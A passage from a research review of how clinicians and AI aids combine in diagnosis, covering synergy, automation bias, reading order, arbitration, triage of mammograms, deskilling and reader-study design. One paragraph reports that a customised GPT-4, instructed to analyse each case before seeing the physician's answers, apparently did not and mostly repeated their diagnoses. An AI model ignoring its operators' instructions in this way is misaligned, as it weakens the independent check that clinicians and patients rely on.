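The first three studies show synergy and the other four do not. Campagner and colleagues attribute synergy partly to "functional de-correlation" between human and AI errors. If that means the two parties' errors overlap little, the counts do not support it. The radiologists reading knee scans and their aid erred almost independently, but the pair showed no synergy. In colorectal endoscopy, the pair showed synergy even though the endoscopists and the aid were both wrong on the same case twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Using φ leads to the same conclusion, since it is almost the same for colorectal endoscopy (0.36) as for heart tracings (0.35) and small-bowel inflammation (0.37), where the pair did worse than the aid alone.

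The phrase could instead mean that clinicians settle disagreements with the AI in favour of whichever is right. This reading fits the results but largely restates the theorem. Clinicians settled more disagreements correctly than they would have by always siding with the better member in the three studies with synergy, and fewer in the other four.

Overlap between the clinician's and the AI's errors limits how much the pair can gain from resolving disagreements well. At least one of the two was right in 95% of judgements on the spinal X-rays, but only 87% in colorectal endoscopy. When overlap is low, more of the errors can be corrected, but the clinician still has to recognise them.

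#### Did accurate aids discourage correction?

The four studies without synergy were also the only four in which the aid was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a much better aid can erode people's willingness to correct it. But clinicians in those studies did not defer much. When their first answer was right and the aid was wrong, they switched only 9% to 15% of the time, compared with 36% for the endoscopists in the colorectal study, which did show synergy.

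The more common mistake was to reject good advice. When the aid was right and their first answer was wrong, radiologists reading knee scans accepted the aid's answer only 16% of the time. Clinicians in the other three studies without synergy did so 34% to 41% of the time, compared with 77% in colorectal endoscopy and 81% for spinal X-rays.

Synergy is also harder to achieve with a better aid for a simpler reason. If the aid is right in two thirds of disagreements, clinicians who usually keep their own answer will usually be wrong to do so. The same habit causes far fewer errors when the clinicians are more accurate than the aid. Clinicians assessing ulcerative colitis accepted right advice 34% of the time and followed wrong advice 22% of the time. Those assessing small-bowel inflammation responded to the aid slightly better, accepting right advice equally often but following wrong advice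 only 15% of the time. Yet only the ulcerative colitis study showed synergy, because its clinicians were more accurate than the aid to begin with. Synergy therefore does not measure how well clinicians use advice.

#### How far the seven studies can be trusted

Five of the seven aids were simulated, and only those for spinal X-rays and colorectal endoscopy were real. In a simulation, the overlap between the aid's errors and the clinicians' errors depends on where the researchers place the aid's errors, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a real product and clinicians would err on the same cases. Both real aids produced synergy, and clinicians accepted most of the good advice from each, but two studies are too few to tell whether this was because the aids were real.

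The spinal study used only 12 images, so its joint-error figure depends on the few that the aid got wrong. In the ulcerative colitis study, the pair's lead over the clinicians was 1.6 percentage points on 30 cases, and another 30 cases could easily reverse it. In three studies, the published counts are larger than the number of readers multiplied by the number of cases, and for the heart tracings they are exactly twice as large. Campagner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

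As in the voice study by Hou and colleagues, clinicians always answered first, so some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look. In colorectal endoscopy, the final decision was right 245 times when both the endoscopist's first answer and the aid's were wrong, so the aid's answer could not have supplied those corrections. Endoscopists also abandoned 173 right answers that the aid shared. Without these changes, the pair would still have outperformed the endoscopists alone, by 2.7 points instead of 3.4, but a second look may also have helped when the endoscopist and the aid disagreed.

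### Synergy across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields. Differences in performance were measured in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

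Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, the pair outperformed both members when people were more accurate than the AI (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (an effect size of 0.54). They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting bird photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score.

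The proposed explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This may be true, but the comparison of ulcerative colitis with small-bowel inflammation shows that the pattern can arise without it. People who mostly keep their own answers stay close to the accuracy they have without the AI. If they are more accurate than the AI, a small improvement is enough for the pair to outperform both members, but if the AI is more accurate, the improvement has to be larger than the gap between them.

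The definition also makes synergy slightly harder to find than it should be. Researchers compare the pair with whichever member scored higher, and that member may have scored higher partly by chance. If a clinician and an aid each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points, the higher of the two scores will average about 81%. This bias is too small to explain a large shortfall, but it matters when the two members are nearly equal in accuracy, which is when the ideal combination would gain most.

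The same researchers now run a review that AI agents update as new experiments appear. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), so more capable AI has not made it typical for pairs to outperform both members. However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measure of how the AI performed alone, and results varied greatly between experiments.

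AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, and an agent built on a different family of models checked more. They acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors, so agreement between the agents does not prove the numbers are right. The new review also leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, and its results apply more to language models than to software that marks mammograms.

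Liu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 52 studies in clinical settings and also found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI rarely achieve full complementarity. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) reproduces the review's abstract.

Most of the experiments behind these averages gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. A typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

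The difference between experiments with and without feedback was larger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (−0.31). With both, it was 0.30, but that estimate comes from 24 comparisons (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). No experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

Feedback can teach people who tends to be right in which disagreements, so it is a plausible way to acquire the knowledge that Peng and colleagues consider necessary. Feedback was not enough in the dot experiment, perhaps because the simulated aid's errors followed no pattern that participants could learn. Real aids fail more on some kinds of case than on others, but screening radiologists get delayed or noisy feedback, which Berger and colleagues expect to obstruct learning.

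People and AI can also do different parts of the work instead of both answering every question. In the 2026 review, experiments that divided the work showed more synergy (p = 0.031). The 2024 review found no significant effect, but it included only four comparisons in which tasks were divided in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer result as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

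## Reading order, second reading and arbitration

A hospital that adopts an aid has to decide when clinicians will see its output and whether a clinician will look at every case. The reading order determines which judgements can influence others and how many people look at a case the aid has got wrong, but it doesn't make a faint tumour easier to see.

| Workflow | Where influence can enter |
|---|---|
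| Clinician first, aid second | When the clinician reconsiders, and earlier if the clinician relies on the coming check |
| Clinician and aid together | At every stage, from searching the image to deciding |
| Aid first, clinician second | At every stage, because the clinician starts from the aid's answer |
| Aid as a separate second reader | At arbitration, when somebody settles a disagreement between the aid and the first reader |
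| Triage, with the aid clearing some cases alone | Not on the cleared cases, which no clinician sees, but possibly on the rest, if clinicians know why they received them |

Sossavi and colleagues tested the third arrangement by having four radiologists review mammograms that either the AI or a colleague had already annotated. The radiologists could accept, delete or add marks. For first readings of equal accuracy, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI, mainly because the radiologists deleted more of the AI's false marks. Final accuracy was still lower after AI readings (80.8%) than after human ones (85.0%), because the AI had placed more false marks.

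The radiologists were less good at adding cancers that the first reader had missed. Human and AI first readers missed 52 cancers in total, counting each reading separately, and the second readers found 20 of these. If the errors were independent, a radiologist with the human first readers' average sensitivity of 84% would have found about 44. The experiment cannot show whether the second readers missed the other 32 because the cancers were faint or because the absence of marks reassured them.

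Few experiments compare reading orders directly. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies and found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other. Such reviews mostly compare studies with different tasks and tools, so something other than reading order may explain the result.

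### When the model sees the clinician's answer

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 in one of two orders. One group could consult the model from the start. The other group first wrote down their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and those answers into the model and revised them.

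Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the model. Those who used it from the start scored 85%, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who used the model from the start scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first therefore gave no measurable advantage in accuracy, at least with a model that scored higher than the physicians.

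The customised model had instructions to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. The researchers suspected from the transcripts that it did not, so they compared 29 cases from each group. When the model answered second, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list included all three diagnoses of a physician working separately on the same case in 3%.

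These percentages are rough because they come from 14 cases and one case in an unplanned analysis, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It shows that the model's list became less useful as a check. The model gave five diagnoses, and if three are the physician's own, only two places remain for anything the physician overlooked. The difference does not show how often the model repeated mistakes, since many of the physicians' diagnoses may have been right.

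Clinicians and the model can therefore influence each other, so a hospital that asks clinicians to commit to an answer first also has to hide their answers from the model until it has produced its own. Software could do this by sending the model only the case. Mammography software that analyses only the images does not have this problem.

### Checks after the clinician has finished

An aid cannot affect a decision that the clinician has already made. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how a screening service in north-east Scotland used this principle in a study of 10,889 women. Radiologists and other trained readers first read every mammogram twice and settled their disagreements without the AI. If they decided not to recall a woman whose images the AI had flagged, the service released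 the AI's result and somebody looked at the images again.

This happened for 1,345 women. The reviewers recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that ordinary reading had found. Most reviews took 30 seconds or less, but recalls rose by 11% and the reading workload by 6%. The AI could add a recall but never cancel one, so a missing mark could not lead anyone to clear a suspicious image. The remaining risk is that readers become less careful because they know a check will follow.

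*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar check on 25,104 chest X-rays. Software compared each image with the radiologist's signed report and flagged 5,289 possible omissions. A radiologist employed by the software company dismissed all but 47, spending about three seconds on each case, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those. The first review therefore took little time, less than nine minutes per confirmed finding. But the study did not follow up the other 5,242 patients, and a reviewer who rejects 99% of alerts at that speed may reject some correct ones.

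### Do arbitrators overrule correct flags?

When two people read each mammogram, a third person or a panel arbitrates if they disagree. An AI can replace one of the two readers. If the human reader does not see the AI's output, the AI influences people only at arbitration. However, arbitrators can also discard what the AI has found.

In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, a radiologist and the AI found many cancers that two radiologists had missed, but these detections were counted before arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) added arbitration for two of the same screening services. Pairs drawn from 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a set of 45,602 women whose later outcomes the researchers knew. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

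| When doctors diagnosed the cancer | Cancers | Two human readers: flagged by either | Two human readers: recalled after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged by either | Human and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

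Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI flagged 70 more cancers than the two human readers. After arbitration, the difference was nine, too small to rule out chance. Among cancers that screening had originally missed, arbitrators recalled 41% of those flagged by either of two human readers, but only 25% of those flagged by a human reader or the AI.

In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI's flags on 93 women who had cancer. The other reader had also flagged some of these women, because one of the services arbitrates even when both readers want a recall. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of these, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so its flag was right by luck. In the other 48, it had correctly marked at least one cancer, but some of those images also had false marks that could have distracted the arbitrators.

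The arbitrators nevertheless had good reason to be sceptical. They also rejected the AI's flags on 2,307 healthy women. Accepting every flag they rejected would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer, compared with between four and five under ordinary reading by two people. Arbitrators would need better information, rather than more trust in the AI, to pick out the correct flags.

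The arbitrators had information that the AI did not use, including earlier mammograms. Three quarters of the 93 cases had earlier images, compared with half of all arbitrated cases in the AI group. In the Scottish study, reviewers most often dismissed a flag because the breast had not changed noticeably. This is usually sensible, but a slow-growing cancer may also look unchanged. If the AI compared images over time, arbitrators might have one less reason to discount its opinion.

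Arbitration also uses some of the time the AI saves. In Warren and colleagues' study, the share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at one service and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time still falls by 36% and 44% at the two services. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* estimated similar savings of 30% to 45%, with arbitrations rising from 3.3% to 12.3%. Kelly and colleagues point out that some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so a service could save radiographers' time while giving its radiologists more work.

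### Cases that the aid decides alone

A programme saves the most time if nobody reads the cases that the AI scores as low risk. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, estimated how many cancers this would miss, using 122,969 Norwegian examinations in which independent reading by two radiologists had led to the detection of 752 cancers. If the AI alone had cleared the half of examinations with the lowest scores, radiologists would have done half as many readings and screening would have missed 17 of the 752 cancers. If it had cleared the lowest-scoring 90%, radiologists would have done a tenth of the readings and screening would have missed 99.

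Keeping one radiologist on the low-scoring half would have caught 12 of the 17 missed cancers. This would have taken about 61,500 more readings, or roughly 5,100 for each cancer found. But the calculation used decisions radiologists made without knowing the scores. A radiologist who knows that the AI has rated a whole batch as low risk may read it less carefully and find fewer than 12.

De Vries and colleagues simulated a more cautious rule, in which the AI replaces the second human reader only when neither it nor the first reader sees a reason for recall. At one cut-off, this reduced the workload by 37% and lost none of the 106 cancers that ordinary reading had found. The AI had therefore flagged every one of these cancers that the first reader missed and the second caught. This is encouraging evidence about joint misses, but it leaves out cancers that ordinary reading missed, and the three-year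 follow-up that would reveal many of them is not yet available.

Another approach is to let the AI decide only when it is confident. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated an early version, and a Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested a newer one in 2025. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, reports that the team used 41,469 old mammograms, half to choose the cut-offs and half to test them. The AI decided when its uncertainty was low and two radiologists read the rest, which cut radiologists' workload by 38% without significantly changing the recall or cancer detection rates.

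The AI was much better at telling cancers from healthy cases when it was certain. Verboom reported that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about. Routing by uncertainty therefore sends radiologists many cases that are hard for both them and the AI. These cases benefit from two readings, but the radiologists' task is no easier.

It also offers no protection when the AI is confidently wrong. The AI's decision would have led to only one missed cancer among those that screening had originally detected. One of the two radiologists had also seen nothing suspicious in that woman's images, and she was recalled only because the other disagreed. One case proves little, but it shows how a second human reader can catch an error that the AI shares with the first.

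### How assumptions about behaviour change a simulation

These calculations mostly assume that the AI does not change how people read. A 2024 simulation based on 149,105 examinations from the screening programme in Victoria, Australia, tested scenarios both with and without such an influence. The results without it were as follows.

| Pathway | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in human readings |
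|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third arbitrating | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| AI replaces one of the first two | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| AI alone decides the clearest cases | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| AI sends 90% of cases to a single radiologist | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |

The researchers then let radiologists change their decisions in up to half of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. In one version the radiologists changed only when the AI was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third, which represented automation bias, regardless of who was right.

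The pathway with a single radiologist for most cases changed the most. Its sensitivity ranged from 3.4 percentage points above the current system's, if radiologists adopted half of the AI's corrections, to 6.7 points below it, if they adopted half of its mistakes. This pathway looked worst when the AI had no influence on radiologists, and it could become the best or remain the worst depending on how often they adopted the AI's corrections and mistakes, which nobody had measured. Replacing one reader with the AI was safer because only the arbitrator saw the AI's output. Arbitrators could defer to the AI in about 30% of disagreements, whether or not it was right, before sensitivity fell below the current system's.

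The simulation probably overestimated how often arbitrators recall cancers. Its arbitrator recalled 97.5% of the cancers it received, a rate taken from cases on which two radiologists had disagreed. In the study by Warren and colleagues, real arbitrators recalled only 12 of the 44 interval cancers that the human reader or the AI had flagged. Replacing one reader with the AI led to 33 more cancers being found in the whole Australian simulation, so arbitrators who often dismissed the AI's flags could eliminate that gain.

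### What trials of whole workflows measure

The Swedish MASAI trial avoids such assumptions because radiologists used the AI in live screening. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe its procedure in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists looked at the images first without the AI's marks and then with them.

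*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with ordinary reading by two radiologists. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 44% reduction in reading and describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results.

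This is strong evidence that the workflow as a whole was at least roughly as safe as ordinary reading in that programme, and it found more cancers with much less work. Other live studies support the same conclusion. De Vries and colleagues report that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. In Denmark, AI-assisted screening found one more cancer per 1,000 women and reduced recalls by about a fifth.

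MASAI cannot show which part of the workflow produced the benefit, because the AI group differed from the control group in several ways. The AI's marks may have drawn attention to cancers that radiologists would have overlooked. Reserving double reading for high-scoring examinations may also have helped, since people find a larger share of cancers when cancers are common. A third group with the same triage but no marks would have separated these effects.

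The overall result also does not show whether the AI led radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have found. Screening detected about 74 more cancers in the AI group, but radiologists might have found 74 extra and missed none, or found 94 extra and missed 20 because a low score or a missing mark reassured them.

### Remedies for automation bias

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement before they see a model's answer, in every case. The trial by Everett and colleagues gives no sign that this improves accuracy. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians rarely abandoned a correct first answer after seeing a model's suggestions, but the model, GPT-5, was much more accurate than they were, so fewer of its suggestions could have misled them. Amoei and colleagues also cite a trial in which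 cognitive forcing, which teaches people to pause and question their first diagnosis, did not reduce medical students' errors.

Still, recording a clinician's first answer makes it possible to check whether they changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, comparing answers from before and after physicians consulted the model showed that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%. Answering first added an average of 57 seconds per case, though this difference could be due to chance. Among physicians who followed the instructions, it added 92 seconds. That delay is small for an occasional difficult diagnosis but large for a screening mammogram, which takes about a minute to read.

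Showing clinicians how uncertain the aid's predictions are could help them decide when to rely on it, if the uncertainty is informative, as it was in the Dutch study. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did worse when they saw uncertain predictions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran that experiment, to let the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and to offer help on the others only when the clinician is unsure. The proposal is a sensible response to the results, but it would not help a clinician who is confident and wrong.

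The evidence for explanations is weaker. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that clinicians interviewed in one study regarded them as essential for trust, but that does not show that explanations improve decisions. In the experiments with wrong suggestions, heatmaps and other explanations helped in one small study and made little difference in a larger one. Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should show the type of abnormality and a confidence level for each mark. This is more promising than a general account of how the software works because arbitrators could check it against the image, but nobody has tested whether it would have prevented the 48 correctly marked cancers from being missed.

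Conti and colleagues recommend training, but physicians with 20 hours of training still followed a language model's advice when it contained deliberate errors. Feedback on real outcomes may be more useful than general warnings, and Warren and colleagues propose it for arbitrators. A simpler measure is to tell second readers whether the first reader was a person or the AI. When Sossavi and colleagues did this, the share of readings in which second readers corrected an error rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. The study involved only four second readers, so other services should test this measure before relying on it.

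Amoei and colleagues would send every disagreement between a clinician and a model to an independent second clinician, because automatically deferring to either party would defeat the purpose of having two. Arbitration in breast screening is the nearest existing practice, but the arbitrators in the study by Warren and colleagues saw both earlier opinions and knew which was the AI's, so they were not independent in this sense. A fairer test would have some arbitrators judge the marked area without knowing who had marked it. If they recalled more of the correctly marked cancers, distrust of the AI would partly explain why so few were recalled in the study, and if not, the cancers were probably too faint.

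Even a perfect arbitrator can correct only the errors that reach arbitration. In that study, neither the human reader nor the AI flagged 250 of the 723 cancers, so these never reached it. Most of the 250 were probably invisible or not yet present, but arbitration could not have caught the rest.

### Loss of skill

All of these remedies depend on clinicians who can still judge a case well without the aid. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether regular use of an aid weakens that ability. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

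Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software to highlight something, which might be easier to reverse.

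Reading mammograms is a different task, and no screening trial described here measured whether radiologists became worse at reading without AI. The risk would probably differ between workflows. In the Scottish study, people made every initial decision without the AI's output, so they kept practising. Radiologists who always see the AI's marks, or never see the cases it clears, get less practice at the independent judgement that the programme relies on when the AI is wrong. A programme could monitor their unaided performance by having them read a random sample of examinations without the AI each year.

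## Standalone tests, reader studies and regulatory review

Developers usually test an aid in several stages before clinicians rely on it, though some products skip some stages. Not all of the stages can show whether clinicians and the aid fail on the same cases, or why.

| Stage | What it measures | Can it show shared difficulty? | Can it show influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone test | The aid's accuracy on stored cases | Only if clinicians judged the same cases separately | No |
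| Reader study | Clinicians' accuracy with and without the aid | Yes, from the unaided readings | Yes, if the aid fails on enough cases |
| Usability test | Whether clinicians understand the aid and can operate it | No | It can show signs of it |
| Silent running | The aid's accuracy on live cases, with its output hidden | Yes, once outcomes are known | No |
| Early supervised use | How clinicians use the aid with patients | Not separately from influence | Only with a comparison group |

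In a standalone test, the developer runs the software on stored cases with known outcomes and counts the cancers it marks and the marks it places on harmless areas. No clinician takes part, so a large test costs little more than a small one. The test could also measure shared difficulty cheaply if the cases came with the decisions of radiologists who had read them without the software, as in the study by Kelly and colleagues. The cases would also need long follow-up to identify cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed.

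### How a reader study works

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes how developers of detection aids should test clinicians who use them. The usual design is the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several clinicians judge the same set of cases with and without the aid. In the fully crossed version, every clinician judges every case both ways, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

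When readers see the aid's marks from the start, the FDA recommends a crossover design with separate sessions, and random assignment of readers and cases to reduce bias. One way to do this is to split both readers and cases in half.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Readers in group 1 | Cases A with the aid, cases B without | Cases A without the aid, cases B with |
| Readers in group 2 | Cases A without the aid, cases B with | Cases A with the aid, cases B without |

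When the order of the two conditions is balanced across readers, practice and fatigue affect both about equally. The sessions should also be at least four weeks apart so that readers forget the cases. This interval, called the washout period, does not replace a balanced order, and the study by Taib and colleagues lacked a balanced order.

The FDA accepts a sequential design for an aid that readers consult only after finishing their own search. The reader records a decision, then immediately sees the aid's marks and revises the decision. This removes the variation between sessions, but the FDA warns that readers get extra time on each case and may "undercall", or report too little, on the first reading. Either problem would make the aid look more useful than it is.

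Reader studies usually compare aided reading with unaided reading. For second-look aids, the FDA also mentions comparison with double reading by two clinicians, which is harder to beat because a second clinician, like the aid, catches some lapses of attention.

Readers in these studies often rate their suspicion on a scale, such as 1 to 100, and also decide whether to recall the patient. Researchers can use the ratings to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. The FDA recommends including a summary of the ROC curve in the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity from the actual recall decisions as secondary results.

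Those secondary results are important for assessing automation bias because an aid that only makes readers more reluctant to recall anyone will cause them to miss more cancers without changing the area under the curve. In the 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers with the aid recalled far fewer cancers, yet d′ was about equal in the two groups.

### Variation between readers and between cases

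A reader study tests particular readers on particular cases, and a different sample of either would give a somewhat different result. For a fully crossed study with R readers and C cases, the uncertainty in the aid's average effect is

variance = (variance between readers)/R + (variance between cases)/C + (remaining variance)/(R × C)

The remaining variance comes from readers' individual reactions to particular cases and their ordinary inconsistency. Suppose the standard deviation of the aid's effect on sensitivity is 5 percentage points between readers, 20 between cancers and 50 for the remainder.

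| Readers | Cancers | Standard error of the aid's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 60 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 300 | 2.2 points |

Studying five times as many cancers helps more than recruiting five times as many readers, because more readers cannot show whether these 60 cancers are typical. An analyst who treated the 600 pairs of decisions in the first row as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 3.7, and might report an effect that would not appear in another set of cases. The FDA therefore recommends confidence intervals that account for variation in both readers and cases and, where appropriate, for uncertainty in the reference standard.

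Estimates of the aid's effect are much less precise for the cancers it misses. An aid that marks 90% of cancers misses only 6 of the 60. With 10 readers, the 95% confidence interval for its effect on those six is about 21 percentage points either way. With 50 readers it is still 17 points, and adding more readers could not bring it below 16. To get within 10 points with 10 readers, the study would need about 28 missed cancers, and therefore 280 cancers in total. A more accurate aid leaves fewer failures in which to observe clinicians, so if it missed only 5% of cancers, the study would need 560.

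Researchers could select cancers that the aid had missed, as Taib and colleagues did. The FDA allows developers to include extra cancers, and even extra cases that are difficult for clinicians, which it calls a stress test, but it does not recommend choosing cases by how the aid performed on them. Its position is reasonable for estimating the average effect, because a set full of the aid's failures would make the aid look worse than it is. A separate study of selected failures could avoid this bias if researchers analysed cases with correct and incorrect output separately and weighted the results by how often the aid fails.

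### An average that hides opposite effects

In this invented example, readers find the same number of cancers with and without the aid.

| Cancers | Number | Aid marks | Readers find without aid | Readers find with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 76 | 68 | 74 |
| Hard | 20 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With the aid, readers found six more of the easy cancers, most of which it marked, and six fewer of the hard ones, most of which it left unmarked. These changes cancel out in the bottom row, so a study that reported only that row would show no effect on sensitivity. In a clinic where half the cancers were hard, sensitivity would fall from about 73% to 61%. Povyakalo and colleagues suspected opposite effects like these in the British trial, though in different groups of readers.

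The FDA recommends reporting results separately for cases grouped by characteristics such as lesion type, size and location. This would reveal the problem only if hard cancers differed from easy ones in one of those characteristics, and the FDA does not expect the study to have enough cases to draw a firm conclusion about each group. Researchers could also split the results by whether the aid was right. This requires no new data, since the software has already processed every case.

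Grading a cancer's difficulty by how many of the study's own unaided readers missed it is less reliable. Readers miss some cancers by chance, and those would look easier in the aided session even if the aid had no effect. A separate group of readers could grade the difficulty instead.

### How a test full of cancers changes readers' thresholds

A reader who knows that cancer is common should recall women on weaker suspicion. In signal detection theory, for a reader with a d′ of 2, raising the prevalence from 0.8% to 50% lowers the best threshold for recall by 2.4 standard deviations, regardless of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false recall.

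*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how large the effect can be. The researchers took mammograms from 379 Swedish women whose cancer was diagnosed within two years and 379 who stayed healthy. Radiologists had originally read them in ordinary screening. Three other radiologists, who were not told that half the women had cancer, read the set in pairs and discussed any case that either had flagged. They read it first without AI and again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI.

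| | Cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 307 | 124 | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 284 | 53 | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone (flags, not recalls) | 261 | 15 | 69% | 96% |

The researchers think the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and lowered their thresholds without intending to. Other differences may have contributed. Unlike the original radiologists, the study radiologists did not know about earlier biopsies or any symptoms the women had reported, and their decisions affected no patients.

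With AI, the study radiologists became stricter again. The AI may have done little more than move their threshold part of the way back to normal, without making them much better at telling cancers from healthy cases. A standard ROC curve through the first two rows of the table predicts a sensitivity of 74% at the specificity they reached with AI, and they achieved 75%. This calculation assumes that suspicion varies more among cancers than among healthy cases. If it varies equally, d′ rose from 1.3 to 1.8, which would be a real improvement.

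The AI might have the opposite effect in a clinic, so a hospital that relied on the reader study alone could expect the wrong change. The researchers suggest that the AI pulled readers towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity. In the test, this meant recalling fewer women and missing more cancers. Radiologists in ordinary screening had recalled only 61% of these cancers, fewer than the AI flagged, so the same pull could lead them to recall more women and find more cancers.

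The net loss of 23 cancers is the difference between 39 that the radiologists recalled only without AI and 16 that they recalled only with it. Some of these changes probably reflect ordinary inconsistency between sessions. Another unaided session would have shown how many changes to expect from inconsistency alone.

Field trials avoid artificial prevalence, but the FDA acknowledges that they may be impractical for rare diseases because they need so many patients. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) said in comments to the agency that prospective trials of AI devices are still relatively lacking.

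### Usability tests and silent running

In a usability test, a few clinicians carry out realistic tasks with the aid while observers look for misunderstandings. A test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that one clinician in ten would make. For example, it might show that some readers take a low score beside a mark to mean that the area is harmless. The developer could then change the display before anyone used the aid on patients. But such a test includes too few people and cases to estimate how often clinicians miss the aid's errors.

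Silent running, also called shadow deployment, means running the software on live cases without showing clinicians its output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) recommends checking a tool's accuracy on the target population before introducing it, and silent running is one way to do that. It also reveals technical failures, such as images the software cannot process.

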